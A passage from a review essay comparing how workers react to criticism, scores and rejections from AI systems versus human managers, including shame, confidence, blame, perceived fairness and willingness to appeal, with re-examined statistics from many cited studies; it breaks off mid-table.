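Studies of criticism at work give a clearer view of the two claims, because researchers have measured both how ashamed people feel and how much they doubt their ability. *Shame or Anger?* (2026) begins with a vignette study of 265 employed people in China. They read about an employee who had failed to meet expectations and was criticized by either a manager or an AI evaluation system. The text was otherwise identical. Participants rated how the employee would feel, on scales from 1 to 5.

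Participants expected Chen Yu to feel more shame after the manager's criticism (3.57 against 2.88) and more anger after the AI's (2.25 against 2.05). Dividing these differences in means by the standard deviations gives effect sizes of about 0.89 for shame and 0.27 for anger. The paper reports effect sizes of 0.777 and 0.762, but these numbers match the standard deviations of the answers. The average anger rating was below the middle of the scale in both groups, so most participants did not expect Chen Yu to be very angry with either critic.

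The researchers asked about a fictional employee so that participants would not hide embarrassing reactions of their own. But this means the answers reflect what participants think others feel, and a common belief that machines are infuriating could produce the same result.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback*, asked people about their own reactions. In the first two of their three experiments, participants imagined that they worked for a media company and had received a report ranking them in the bottom 30% of their department. In the third, they suggested ideas for a coffee area at work and then received false feedback that their ideas were in the bottom 30%. The feedback came from either a manager or an AI, in nearly the same wording. The researchers measured shame and self-efficacy, which is a person's confidence that they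 can do a task. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 5.

| Experiment | Shame after a manager's criticism | Shame after an AI's criticism | Confidence after a manager's criticism | Confidence after an AI's criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (293 people, China) | 3.59 | 3.34 | 2.61 | 2.37 |
| 2 (207 people, United States) | 3.47 | 3.05 | 3.45 | 2.63 |
| 3 (272 people, China) | 3.04 | 2.67 | 2.83 | 2.46 |

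In all three experiments, people felt less shame after criticism from an AI than from a manager, which supports the claim that AI criticism hurts less. But they were also less confident in their ability after the AI's criticism, by about 0.8 standard deviations in the American experiment. If they had regarded the AI's verdict as weak evidence about themselves, their confidence should have been higher after its criticism than after a manager's.

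Li and colleagues think that AI criticism damages confidence because it seems accurate and unbiased. They did not ask participants whether they saw it that way, but the third experiment offers some indirect support. Before the main task, participants took a test about AI and were falsely told that they had done better than either 10% or 90% of other people. Those told they knew a lot about AI were much less confident after criticism from the AI than after criticism from the manager (2.40 against 3.07). Those told they knew little showed no significant difference (2.52 against 2.61). The people who felt they understood AI therefore took its criticism more seriously, though one might have expected them to be readier to find fault with it.

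The lower confidence might instead come from employees who think no less of their skills but expect to keep failing because they believe a rigid system will never recognize good work. This reading is less natural because the questions were about ability, such as whether people felt confident that they could do their jobs, but the experiments cannot rule it out.

The researchers also asked about withdrawal, such as thoughts of staying away from work. Withdrawal rose with both shame and lost confidence. In the second experiment, the AI's criticism lowered withdrawal by 0.10 points by causing less shame, but raised it by 0.12 points by reducing confidence. In the third, it lowered withdrawal by 0.09 points and raised it by 0.08 in the same ways. A company that switched to AI criticism to spare its employees' feelings might therefore see about as much withdrawal as before.

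### Writing for an AI judge

People who think a machine's judgment means little might also put less effort into work that a machine will judge. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, had 208 Americans write captions for 20 pictures of everyday scenes. About half knew that ChatGPT would grade their captions, and the others knew that a graduate student would. The grader looked for captions that were interesting, effortful and accurate. In both groups, each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture earned a dollar.

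ChatGPT and three graduate students later graded every caption out of 9, including those written for a human and those written for ChatGPT. The grades give mixed evidence on whether people made less effort for the AI. ChatGPT gave an average of 6.32 to captions written for a human and 6.05 to captions written for ChatGPT. The graduate students graded the captions written for ChatGPT slightly higher, at 5.07 compared with 4.97 for those written for a human.

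Length explains part of the disagreement. Captions written for ChatGPT averaged 251 characters and those written for a human averaged 229. Each extra 100 characters raised a caption's grade by about 1 point when students graded it and 0.5 when ChatGPT did. At that rate, the students should have graded the captions written for ChatGPT about 0.22 points higher, but they graded them only 0.10 higher. Once Almog and colleagues adjusted for length, both the students and ChatGPT gave higher grades to the captions written for a human, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation.

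It isn't obvious that this adjustment is appropriate. Longer captions usually contain more detail, as the researchers note, so some of the extra length may reflect extra effort. They suggest that people writing for a human kept their captions short because they thought a human would prefer concise, polished ones. If so, both groups may have been trying to please their grader but guessed differently about what would work.

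People pasted text into 20.1% of the captions they wrote for ChatGPT and 10.4% of those they wrote for a human, which is the strongest sign that they put in less effort for ChatGPT. Pasting suggests they had help from another tool, perhaps ChatGPT itself. They also spent less time on each caption for ChatGPT (85 seconds, compared with 94 for a human), but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for pasting. So people who wrote their own captions seem to have spent about as long on them for ChatGPT as for a human.

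Some participants may have felt freer to take shortcuts because no human would think less of them, which would fit the findings on shame. That is different from doubting that ChatGPT could tell a good caption from a bad one. People with a human grader rated their happiness at getting a high score, apart from the money, at 4.41 out of 5, compared with 4.09 for people graded by ChatGPT. Like Yalcin and colleagues' customers, the ChatGPT group got less satisfaction from a machine's approval. The question was only about high scores, so the answers don't show whether a low score from ChatGPT would have bothered people less.

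Freelancers also adjust what they write when they expect a machine to read it. PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026) describes a pilot study in which researchers advertised for an event planner on Upwork. They told half of the applicants that a human would review their application and the other half that a machine would check their skills. Those who expected a machine described themselves as much more analytical and less intuitive. This suggests that they cared about the machine's assessment, whether or not they thought it would be accurate.

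### Shrugging off a score is not challenging it

The experiments on criticism and rejection measured self-blame, shame, confidence, opinions of a company and thoughts of staying away from work. None of these measures shows whether a person would ask someone to check a decision, so the results don't establish that people who find machine scores easy to dismiss also challenge more of them.

Some ways of dismissing a score even make people less likely to challenge it. An applicant who decides that an algorithm rejected them because they would suit a different job avoids blaming themselves, but also accepts the decision as reasonable and so sees no reason to complain. An applicant who broods over a human's rejection is worse off in most respects, but keeps going back over what happened and might eventually notice a mistake.

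Why someone dismisses a score also affects how easily they can challenge it. If Sam thinks the software confuses two words when he says them, he can send his employer a recording for somebody to check. If he thinks no program could ever judge a conversation, his objection is much broader. He can't prove it with one recording, and his employer can't settle it by correcting one error. He may also put up with the problem because it seems permanent, as Coates and Penrod would predict. Meanwhile, his employer still has the 2 out of 5 on file and may use it to decide his pay.

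Anger might lead people to question a machine's score, since angry people blame somebody else and often want to do something about it. The second part of *Shame or Anger?* surveyed 659 employees of nine Chinese companies. Those who reported more criticism from AI systems also reported more anger (a correlation of 0.33), though the link was clear only among people with at least average distrust of algorithms. Angrier employees more often said that they rearranged their work to reduce demands and avoid strain. The survey did not ask whether they had questioned the criticism. If these answers are a guide, people who are angry with a machine protect themselves from the next bad score without challenging the last one.

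That part of the survey needs caution because the correlation between anger and avoiding strain was 0.88, which is implausibly high for a feeling and a way of organizing one's work. Given how consistently people answered each set of questions, we would expect a correlation of only about 0.86 (√(0.824 × 0.907)) even if both sets measured the same thing. Employees may simply have given similar answers to all of these questions. The survey also relied entirely on self-reports, so we cannot tell from it whether the criticism came first.

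Interviews with blind and low-vision job seekers in the United States show that people can reject a machine's judgment without being able to act on that conclusion. The participants in *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) thought that a human recruiter might overlook a formatting problem or recognize relevant experience described in the wrong keywords, but that AI screening would not. One said that the reason for a rejection had "nothing to do with the job". Yet they described automated rejections as damaging to their self-worth and professional identity, and one said that obstacles so early in the process left little hope. They complained that the algorithm, in one participant's words, "filtered you out before you could even get to a human" who might look at the application in context.

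## What decides whether blame turns inward or outward

The blind and low-vision job seekers wanted a human to see their applications because they thought software would miss what was particular to them. Few people would want a program that checks their sales forecasts to consider what is particular to them. This difference may explain why Wang and colleagues found that people took criticism of objective work more personally from an AI than from a manager, while Arlinghaus and colleagues found that applicants blamed themselves less after an algorithm rejected them. But the results could also differ because participants were unsure who had judged them, they expected different things of machines and people, or the researchers measured different reactions.

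### Measurement and context

Lee's *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018) reports an early experiment on the task explanation. The experiment compared algorithmic and human managers on four decisions, some needing mechanical skills and others human skills. *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) looks more closely at what people think an algorithm misses.

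In their first experiment, 199 people read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce, and that either an algorithm or the division managers had chosen the workers. They rated the algorithm's choices as less fair than the managers' (4.21 against 4.92 out of 7). They assumed that the algorithm had used more factors than the managers (7.5 against 6.0) and had taken numbers such as hours worked into account about as much. But they thought it had taken leadership, attitude and potential into account less (4.53 against 5.43), and this belief helped to explain the difference in fairness ratings.

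Explaining the process did not remove this doubt. In another experiment, 213 students prepared for a video interview that could lead to job opportunities. Some read exactly which parts of their answers and body language would count. These details made a human evaluator seem fairer, but not an algorithm. Human involvement did not always help either. When an algorithm set bonuses and staff could adjust them by up to 10%, people judged the process much as they judged the algorithm alone.

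The effect was much smaller in a real workplace. Newman and colleagues asked 1,654 university employees about a new process for deciding raises, promotions and layoffs. Employees rated its fairness 3.35 if an algorithm ran it and 3.52 if a human resources team did, a difference of only 0.11 standard deviations. What the process measured mattered slightly more. Regardless of who ran it, employees rated the process 3.30 if it emphasized numbers and 3.58 if it emphasized qualities such as leadership. Sam's objection to his rating may therefore be mostly about what the software counts, and Marta might object just as much if her manager filled in a scorecard.

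Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues found a similar preference in four studies. People in the role of job applicants thought recruitment by an algorithm was less fair than recruitment by humans, whether or not the humans had an algorithm's help.

These studies measured fairness, not blame. They are relevant to blame if people find a bad result easier to explain away when the procedure seems unfair, as Brockner and colleagues found for procedures in general. But a difference as small as the one at the university would not shift much blame.

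People can also trust a machine's measurements while doubting its understanding. Uhm, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Human analysts or artificial intelligence?*, showed 220 football fans in the United Kingdom a report on the midfielder Kevin De Bruyne, with scores for ten skills, a chart and a map of where he had played. Half the fans read that an AI system had produced the report, and the other half read that professional analysts had. The reports were otherwise identical.

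| Average rating out of 7 | AI named as the source | Analysts named as the source |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | 5.02 | 4.67 |
| Useful for judging the player | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Attentive to what is unique about him | 4.28 | 4.81 |

The researchers had expected the analysts to do better on all three. The differences are moderate, roughly 0.5 to 0.65 standard deviations. If people react the same way to reports about themselves, someone could accept every number in a machine's assessment and still think it had misjudged them. But the fans had no pride at stake, and an AI may have seemed like a natural author for a report that consisted mostly of scores.

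The wider literature fits this pattern. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 442 results from 163 studies that compared reactions to AI and to humans. People favoured AI (d = 0.27) when it seemed more capable than a human and the task did not seem to need a personal approach. Otherwise they favoured humans (d = −0.50). MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* adds that a recruiter may see CV screening as impersonal while applicants see it as very personal. An employer could therefore choose software for work that it considers objective but its employees do not.

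Two results fit less well. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, an AI's criticism of people's ideas for a coffee area hurt their confidence more than a manager's did, though suggesting such ideas is hardly an objective task. Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, found no sign that people reading comments on their computer code trusted an AI more on technical points and a human more on creative ones. That comparison involved only 76 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

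### Doubts about who did the judging

Morris and Maes' experiment also raises the more basic problem that participants may not believe what researchers tell them about the source of their feedback. The 148 participants took a beginners' tutorial on making pictures with code, and a language model wrote all the comments on their work. Morris and Maes told 98 of them that the comments came from an AI. Half of these participants got the comments after five seconds and half after a minute. The other 50 also waited a minute, but were told that a human teaching assistant was reviewing their code.

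At the end, 23 of those 50 (46%) said they did not believe the teaching assistant was real. The 27 who believed or were unsure spent 948 seconds on each part of the tutorial, compared with 741 for people who had waited as long for comments they were told came from an AI. The disbelievers did worst, writing simpler programs than the people told about the AI (d = 0.77), and 26% of them said they had skimmed the comments, compared with 7% to 10% in the other groups.

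Morris and Maes suggest that a human label people don't believe is worse than an honest AI label. That may be true, but they could not assign belief at random, and they asked about it only after the tutorial. People who had lost interest may have been more inclined to conclude that nobody was reading their work. Believers and disbelievers had similar experience with AI and similar opinions of it beforehand, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

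The random assignment allows a different comparison, between everyone who heard that a human was involved and everyone who waited as long for an AI. Its result can be estimated from the two subgroups:

average effect = (share who believed × effect among believers) + (share who disbelieved × effect among disbelievers)

For time spent, this gives 0.54 × 0.61 + 0.46 × (−0.70), or about 0.01 standard deviations. This rough calculation implies that the human label made almost no difference on average. The apparent benefit depends on leaving out the disbelievers. Morris and Maes planned this exclusion before running the experiment, but it may have removed the least interested people from only one group.

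Experiments on criticism could have the same problem, because many of them check only whether participants remember the label. Li and colleagues asked whether a manager or an AI provided the report, and about 90% of people in their first experiment answered correctly. Uhm and colleagues excluded 15 people who named the wrong source. But someone can remember that "Manager Wang" criticized their ideas and still suspect a computer generated the message.

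If the doubters react as they would to a machine, the measured difference between human and machine criticism will shrink. With 46% doubters, a true difference of 0.50 standard deviations would appear as 0.27. This could explain why one study finds a difference and another finds none, but not why two studies find opposite differences. Opposite differences would require the doubters to react more strongly than people who know they are dealing with a machine, as they seem to have done in the coding tutorial. Morris and Maes measured effort rather than blame, so we don't know whether the doubters thought less of themselves or only of the feedback.

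Knowing where feedback comes from matters at work too. In a field experiment, *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (2021) separated the effect of using AI to generate feedback from the effect of telling employees about it. Telling them did harm, though less among those who had been with the firm longer. Managers who write reviews with a language model may create a similar problem even if they don't disclose it. Marót and colleagues (2026) quote a Reddit user who wrote, "I want to know what my manager thinks of my performance, not AI". If Marta suspects that a chatbot wrote her manager's comments, she may react to them more as Sam reacts to his software.

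### Consistency and control

People seem to expect machines to perform consistently, which makes a failure especially disappointing, but they also seem to think machines have little control over what happens, which makes the failure easier to forgive.

In the first experiment in *How do people react to AI failure?* (Jones-Jang and Park, 2023), 541 American adults either read about a patient who died after brain surgery or imagined losing a lawsuit over their life savings. A human or an AI had performed the surgery or decided the case. Participants rated the outcome as less fair when an AI was responsible (2.28 out of 5) than when a human was (2.72).

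Of this 0.44-point difference, the analysis attributed 0.10 to the belief that the AI had performed less consistently. The belief that it had less control instead made the AI seem 0.03 points fairer, with a confidence interval that starts at zero. Both expectations seem to matter, but together they leave 0.37 points unexplained, more than four fifths of the difference. The measure of consistency is also doubtful. Participants had read about only one operation or verdict, so they could not tell whether the surgeon or jury was consistent, and a low rating may just mean that they thought the job was done badly.

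In the second experiment, 599 people imagined losing a lawsuit or missing out on a dream job. Some read that experts had put their chance of success at 97%, others at 50%. People given 50% odds thought a human and an AI deciding the outcome were about equally fair. With 97% odds, people thought the AI was much less fair, but their view of the human was little different.

Jones-Jang and Park conclude that people punish an AI when it falls short of near-perfect performance. But the 97% described the applicant's chances, based on experience and education, not the AI's reliability. The result may instead mean that people blame a machine when they have good reason to think they deserved better. This would fit Shepperd and colleagues' account of the self-serving bias, in which people who expect to do well look for other causes before they doubt their ability. Sam would then be more likely to fault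 the software if he had years of good ratings behind him. It is less clear why the odds would matter so little when a human decides.

People who forgive the machine could instead blame the company that uses it, the programmers or themselves. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that some of the blame goes to the person working with the machine. In their first experiment, 302 people imagined that they and a partner had discriminated against some applicants while assessing bank loans. The story did not indicate who was at fault. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated their own responsibility at 47.8 if the partner was an AI and 40.8 if it was another employee. In two later experiments, the difference was about 10 points.

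Another experiment, in which participants judged somebody else, linked the effect to the AI's apparent lack of autonomy. People seem to think that an AI does what its designers and users set it up to do, so they see the human as the one who could have acted differently. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found something similar. When a human told an AI to hack bank accounts, or an AI told a human to, participants blamed the human more than the AI.

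However, the loan assessors shared a decision with the AI, while Sam had no part in producing his rating. The finding applies to him only if he feels he had a part in it, like the participant in Springer and colleagues' experiment who thought they hadn't given the mood gauge enough input. Someone whose job is to approve a system's output is much closer to the loan assessors' position.

### Shame and confidence

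Studies' results differ partly because researchers ask different questions. Li and colleagues found more shame after criticism from a manager but less confidence after criticism from an AI, so the same people's responses would seem to support either side, depending on which feeling was measured.

How much participants thought they knew about AI affected their shame as well as their confidence. In the third experiment, people who had supposedly done badly on the test about AI felt much more ashamed after the manager's criticism than after the AI's (3.15 against 2.50 out of 5), while those who had supposedly done well felt about equally ashamed (2.93 and 2.82). Confidence differed only among those who had supposedly done well, who were less confident after the AI's criticism than after the manager's. Which critic seemed harsher therefore depended on the group and on whether the researchers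 measured shame or confidence.

This need not mean that people who know more about AI take its criticism more seriously. A good result on the AI test mainly raised people's confidence after the manager's criticism and barely changed it after the AI's. The result may have made everyone more confident at first, with the AI's criticism then undoing that gain and the manager's leaving it in place. The second experiment avoids this problem because participants rated their own knowledge. The AI's criticism reduced confidence by 1.22 points more than the manager's among people who said they knew a lot about AI, and by 0.37 points more among those who said they knew little. But people who say they know a lot about AI may also differ from the others in other ways.

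Other research supports the finding on shame. *The Effect of Feedback Valence and Feedback Source on Employee Feedback Adoption* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reports that employees lose more face when a human leader criticizes them than when an AI does, and that they act on the AI's criticism more readily. But the absence of a human audience can also make advice easier to ignore. *Employees adhere less to advice on moral behavior from artificial intelligence supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,642 people, who worried less about what an AI supervisor would think of them and were therefore less likely to follow its moral advice.

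None of these three projects asked people what had caused their bad result, and neither shame nor low confidence proves self-blame. Arlinghaus and colleagues' questions about self-blame and brooding seem closer to shame, while Wang and colleagues' questions about causes such as effort seem closer to a judgment about performance. This difference may partly explain why their findings conflict.

Consumer research faces the same difficulty. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21), but argues that this aversion often comes from how researchers study it.

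### Conditions that favour each kind of blame

Of the four explanations for the opposite findings on blame, the task is the best supported. Wang and colleagues asked the same questions about causes throughout, and the answers reversed when they changed the task. The evidence for the other three explanations comes mostly from measures of fairness, effort or feelings rather than blame.

The table compares a bad result from a machine with the same result from a person, except in the row on shared decisions. "More inward" means people blame themselves or doubt their ability more when a machine is involved. Experiments in the same paper count as one study.

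| Condition | Effect of the machine | What researchers measured | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task seems objective | more inward | perceived causes | single study (Wang and colleagues) |
| The task seems to need an understanding of people | less inward | perceived causes | single study (Wang and colleagues); Newman and colleagues and Lavanchy and colleagues support it indirectly, on fairness |
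| The decision is about a job application | less inward | self-blame | single study (Arlinghaus and colleagues) |
| The person had strong reasons to expect success | probably more outward | fairness | single study (Jones-Jang and Park) |
| The person shared the decision with the machine | more inward | responsibility for a joint error | single study (Nyilasy and colleagues) |
| The person claims to know a lot about AI | probably more inward | confidence | single study (Li and colleagues) |
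| The person fears losing face in front of a human critic | probably less inward | shame, loss of face, worry about judgment | several studies (Li and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, Xu and colleagues), none of which asked about causes |
| The person doubts that a human really judged them | unknown | effort | single study (Morris and Maes) |

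## Whether people object less to a machine's decision

Who or what people blame for a bad score only partly determines whether they object to it. Most of the speech-recognition users in Mengesha and colleagues' diary study blamed the technology for its errors, yet nearly all of them changed how they spoke to accommodate it. People can also stay silent without blaming anyone.

Suppose Sam never queries his rating of 2 out of 5. He may think he deserved it because he was careless with his callers. He may think it was fair because, although he had a run of angry callers, the software applied the same rules to everyone. Or he may think no one is to blame because the software meant no harm and nobody chose to mark him down. Only the first reason requires him to blame himself. In the third case, he may even be sure that he did well and that the rating is wrong.

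A person can have these thoughts at the same time, but different facts would undermine each one. Hearing recordings of his good calls might stop Sam thinking he deserved the rating. Learning that the software marks down people with his accent might stop him thinking it was fair. If he found out his employer had known about the fault for a year, he would have somebody to blame.

Wang and colleagues asked people how much they had caused their own results, so their experiments concern "I deserved it". Research on how people respond to unwelcome decisions has mostly been about the other two.

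### Accepting bad news from an AI

*For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments with 2,794 people, most of whom imagined a workplace decision about themselves. In the first, 177 students played interns who had fallen out with another intern over who deserved the credit for a project and an offer to return to the company. Either a human resources manager with ten years' experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data settled the dispute. In the second, 421 American adults imagined a similar dispute over a bonus.

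Participants who lost the dispute thought the AI was fairer than the manager, by 0.72 points on a 7-point scale in the first experiment and 0.53 in the second. Those who won saw no significant difference. Losing the bonus lowered the fairness rating by 2.35 points when a manager decided and by 1.51 when the AI did, so ratings of the AI depended less on the outcome than ratings of the manager did.

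People tend to see decisions that benefit them as fair. In *When AI is fairer than humans*, Miazek and Bocian (2025) found that this bias is weaker when an AI makes the decision. They attribute the difference to people liking AI less than humans and seeing it as having less of a mind.

In two of Choi and Chao's other experiments, participants imagined causing a car accident by speeding on their way to cover a colleague's shift. The company then let them off, suspended them for three months or dismissed them. Participants found dismissal more acceptable when an AI made the decision, because they thought the AI was fairer. Choi and Chao found no such effect for suspension, even though it was also a penalty.

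The employees who lost a bonus also rated the AI as fairer than the manager, although they, unlike the speeding drivers, had no obvious reason to think they deserved to lose it. This suggests that people can find a machine's decision fair without blaming themselves. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where Chao works, wrote in its summary of the research that people were more likely to "accept and internalize" bad outcomes from an AI (HKUST, 2024). This goes further than the data, because none of the experiments asked participants whether they blamed themselves.

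### Dots clicked after a bad verdict

Choi and Chao think an AI seems fairer because it seems unemotional, and people regard emotions as a source of bias. They tested this in the only experiment of the six that measured behaviour. The 218 students had to click on as many dots as they could when the dots appeared on a screen. After a practice round, all of them were told, however well they had done, that either an AI or a research assistant had found their performance unsatisfactory, so they had to do five more practice rounds before the final one.

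The students thought the AI was fairer than the assistant because they saw it as less emotional. Those who thought the decision-maker was fairer also scored higher in the final round, after the researchers adjusted for first scores. The AI's apparent objectivity did not produce the same chain of effects.

Choi and Chao treat the final score as a sign of how much effort people will keep putting in after a bad decision, which is different from whether they would contest the decision. The students also rated fairness after the final round. A student who had just done well might have concluded that the extra practice was a reasonable demand, in which case the score would have affected the fairness rating rather than the reverse.

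### What "question or appeal" refers to

In a 2026 magazine article for managers, Chao and Choi write that when an AI makes a negative decision, people are "far less inclined to question or appeal it". None of the six experiments measured this. The closest measure, used in four of them, was a rating of how acceptable the decision was, from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable).

The research paper defines acceptance as accepting an outcome "without challenging" it, which may explain the article's wording. But participants only rated the decision and weren't asked whether they would challenge it. Someone might not appeal a decision they find unacceptable because an appeal seems hopeless, or might appeal one they find tolerable because they have nothing to lose.

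The effect on acceptance was also small in the largest experiment, in which 1,092 people imagined losing a dispute over a bonus. A manager decided the case for one group, and an AI decided it for the other two. One of the AI groups first read that algorithms trained on managers' past decisions can copy the managers' biases. Choi and Chao report that people thought the AI was fairer than the manager, but that this difference disappeared among those who had read about bias.

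The numbers suggest that the reminder removed only part of the difference. Choi and Chao coded the groups in such a way that each result shows how far a group's fairness rating was from the average of all three groups, and not how far it was from the manager's rating. The plain AI was 0.14 above this average and the AI with the reminder was 0.01 above it. Since the three distances must add up to zero, the manager was 0.15 below it. The differences between groups are therefore:

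AI − manager = 0.14 + 0.15 = 0.29

AI with reminder − manager = 0.01 + 0.15 = 0.16

The reminder reduced the AI's advantage by 0.13 points, or a little less than half. If the groups were about the same size, both this reduction and the remaining 0.16 could be due to chance. Choi and Chao acknowledge in their discussion that the AI's advantage may persist to some degree, but their magazine article describes people reacting the same way to the manager and the AI once they had read about bias.

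The same method gives an estimate of the effect on acceptance. Because the AI seemed fairer than the manager, people found its decision about 0.21 points more acceptable on the 7-point scale. Other feelings about AI could add to this effect or cancel it out, but even on its own it is too small to support "far less inclined".

### Less outrage at a biased algorithm

People may be less angry about a decision they think is unfair if a machine made it. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested this in eight studies with more than 3,900 participants (*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*). They based their main scenario on a recruiting algorithm that Amazon developed and then scrapped because it penalized women's applications.

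In the story, a technology company called AeonTech hires almost no women. An audit traces this to the first stage of recruitment, where each application gets one to five stars and women systematically get fewer. Some participants read that a human resources specialist awarded the stars, and others read that a self-learning algorithm did.

| Average rating from 0 to 100 | Algorithm | Human specialist |
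|---|---|---|
| Motivated by prejudice (study 1, 230 people) | 54 | 72 |
| Discriminatory (study 1) | 80 | 89 |
| Objective (study 1) | 51 | 25 |
| Participants' moral outrage (study 2, 770 people) | 61 | 73 |

Participants were less outraged by the algorithm's discrimination, and their belief that it was less prejudiced accounted for the whole difference. Yet most still thought it had discriminated, and they were still fairly angry about it. They seem to have recognized the wrong but seen the algorithm as less responsible for it, which is a mild form of believing that no one is to blame.

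The finding about outrage looks reliable. The first 240 people in study 2 showed a difference that could have been chance (p = 0.098), so the researchers recruited several hundred more. Adding participants after seeing a disappointing result can produce false positives, but the researchers announced the change in advance, the final difference was far too large to be explained that way, and five further studies found the same effect for discrimination by race, age or gender. The effects in those studies ranged from 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. The smallest came from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, so the true effect is probably modest.

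Bigman and colleagues also found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination when an algorithm had caused it. People gave companies less credit, too, when an algorithm rather than employees had reduced gender inequality.

These participants were observers who had not been rejected themselves. They knew from the audit that women had received lower ratings and at what stage, whereas a woman who applied to AeonTech would know only that she hadn't got the job. The findings therefore apply more to jurors, journalists and colleagues than to the people who receive the scores. Observers' reactions still matter to anyone who objects, because a complaint is harder to win if the people who hear it are less outraged and less inclined to hold the company responsible. But the studies don't show that a rejected applicant would be less angry or less likely to complain.

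### Indifference after unfair treatment

In each of the four experiments in *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024), participants played two games. In the first, either an AI or another person divided money or tasks unfairly, and the participant had to accept the result. In the second, the participant could give up some of their own reward to punish a human player who had behaved selfishly. Economists often use such costly punishment to measure how willing people are to act against unfairness.

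| Experiment | Punished after unfair treatment by an AI | Punished after unfair treatment by a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (499 people) | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| 2a (401 people, a year before ChatGPT's release) | 77.8% | 87.7% |
| 2b (521 people, a year after its release) | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| 3 (1,004 people) | 64.0% | 77.4% |

Punishment was much more common in the later experiments, probably because the researchers had added a fair player who benefited from it. But the two columns differed by 7 to 13 percentage points every time. The difference was almost the same before and after ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people. It also appeared in Experiment 3, even though the first game was about time instead of money and the choices in the second had real consequences.

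Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to blame. People who had been treated unfairly blamed an AI less than they blamed a person, which left them with less desire to punish injustice when they met it again. This is an example of the "no one is to blame" route.

The experiments do not show that people object less to an AI's decision. In the first game, participants could not object to the division, whoever had made it. In the second, the player they could punish was always human. Three of the researchers, Cian, Longoni and Kyung, suggest in The Conversation that a worker might become less likely to report a colleague's unethical behaviour after an AI unfairly assigns them a shift. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from a game about dividing money.

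It is also unclear which of the two groups changed. *AI-induced indifference* implies that unfair AI makes people more passive, but unfair treatment by a person might instead make them keener to punish. The researchers would have needed a group that nobody had treated unfairly to tell these apart. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (2025) raises the related problem that no participants dealt with a neutral or generous AI, so any contact with an AI, fair or unfair, might have had the same effect.

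### Fairer or less fair?

A large American survey points the other way. In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, a report from the research organization RAND, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 5,000 people about two decisions. In the first, a well-qualified applicant sent in a CV, did a video interview and was not offered the job. In the second, a state agency wrongly flagged a claim as possible fraud and refused unemployment benefits to someone who was entitled to them. For each case, respondents were randomly told that either an AI algorithm or human staff had assessed the applicant or claim.

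In the hiring case, 65.3% of people who read about an algorithm thought the process was unfair, compared with 23.4% of those who read about human staff. In the benefits case, the figures were 70.0% and 41.5%. The second difference is somewhat inflated, because people who had read about an algorithm in the hiring case judged the benefits algorithm more harshly. Among those who had read about human staff in the hiring case, 65.4% still thought the benefits algorithm was unfair.

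Choi and Chao's participants thought an AI was fairer when the news was bad, while Treyger and colleagues' respondents thought it was much less fair, most likely because the two groups were thinking of different faults. Treyger and colleagues also asked whether AI or humans generally make better decisions. Among people with an opinion, 58.5% thought AI was less biased and 22.9% thought humans were, but 66.3% thought humans were more accurate and 18.1% thought AI was. Similarly, in the hiring case, respondents were much more likely to think the algorithm might miss the best candidates (79.8%, against 59.8% for human staff), but only slightly more likely to think it might be biased (55.3% against 52.5%).

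Choi and Chao measured fairness by asking how fair and impartial the decision-maker was and how free from bias. Two of these three questions are about bias, the fault that people least associate with machines. Treyger and colleagues asked how fair the process was, so respondents could also take errors into account. The situations may have had a similar effect. When two colleagues both claim credit for a project, the loser is likely to worry that the judge has a favourite. A job applicant may worry more that the judge will miss what they have to offer. Neither team tested this explanation, but if it is right, Sam's reaction depends on whether he suspects favouritism or a mistake.

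In a third study, people thought a hiring decision was about equally fair whether an algorithm, a hiring manager or a manager using an algorithm made it. The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* (2025) describes the experiment. Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler had nearly 250 people apply online for a role they wanted, and the participants then learned which of the three had accepted or rejected them.

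With around 80 people for each kind of decision-maker, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations, but not one as large as in Treyger and colleagues' RAND survey. The results may differ partly because the experiment's participants had gone through an application and received an answer, whereas the survey's respondents read about a stranger described as very well qualified. That description gave respondents a reason to suspect a mistake, and ordinary applicants would not have that reason.

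Piercy and Baumler also told some participants that the decision-maker had made 1,000 hiring decisions and was known to be unbiased. This made a manager seem fairer but an algorithm seem less fair than when bias was not mentioned. Choi and Chao's participants read that AI can be biased, and their fairness ratings also fell slightly, if at all. Any mention of bias may make people consider a fault they had not associated with the machine.

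People's opinion of a decision-maker can also change once they see its decisions. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* describes an online experiment in which more than 60% of participants chose an algorithm over a human to redistribute people's earnings, though not because they were worried about bias. They still thought better of humans' decisions. An employer who surveys staff before introducing scoring software may therefore learn little about how they will react to their scores.

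### Would people complain or sue?

Treyger and colleagues came closest to measuring objections. They asked respondents to imagine that each decision had happened to them and to say how likely they were to take various steps. The table shows how many of those who thought the process was unfair said they were somewhat or very likely to take each step.

| Case and decision-maker | Do nothing | Complain or appeal | Sue | Join a class action |
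|---|---|---|---|---|
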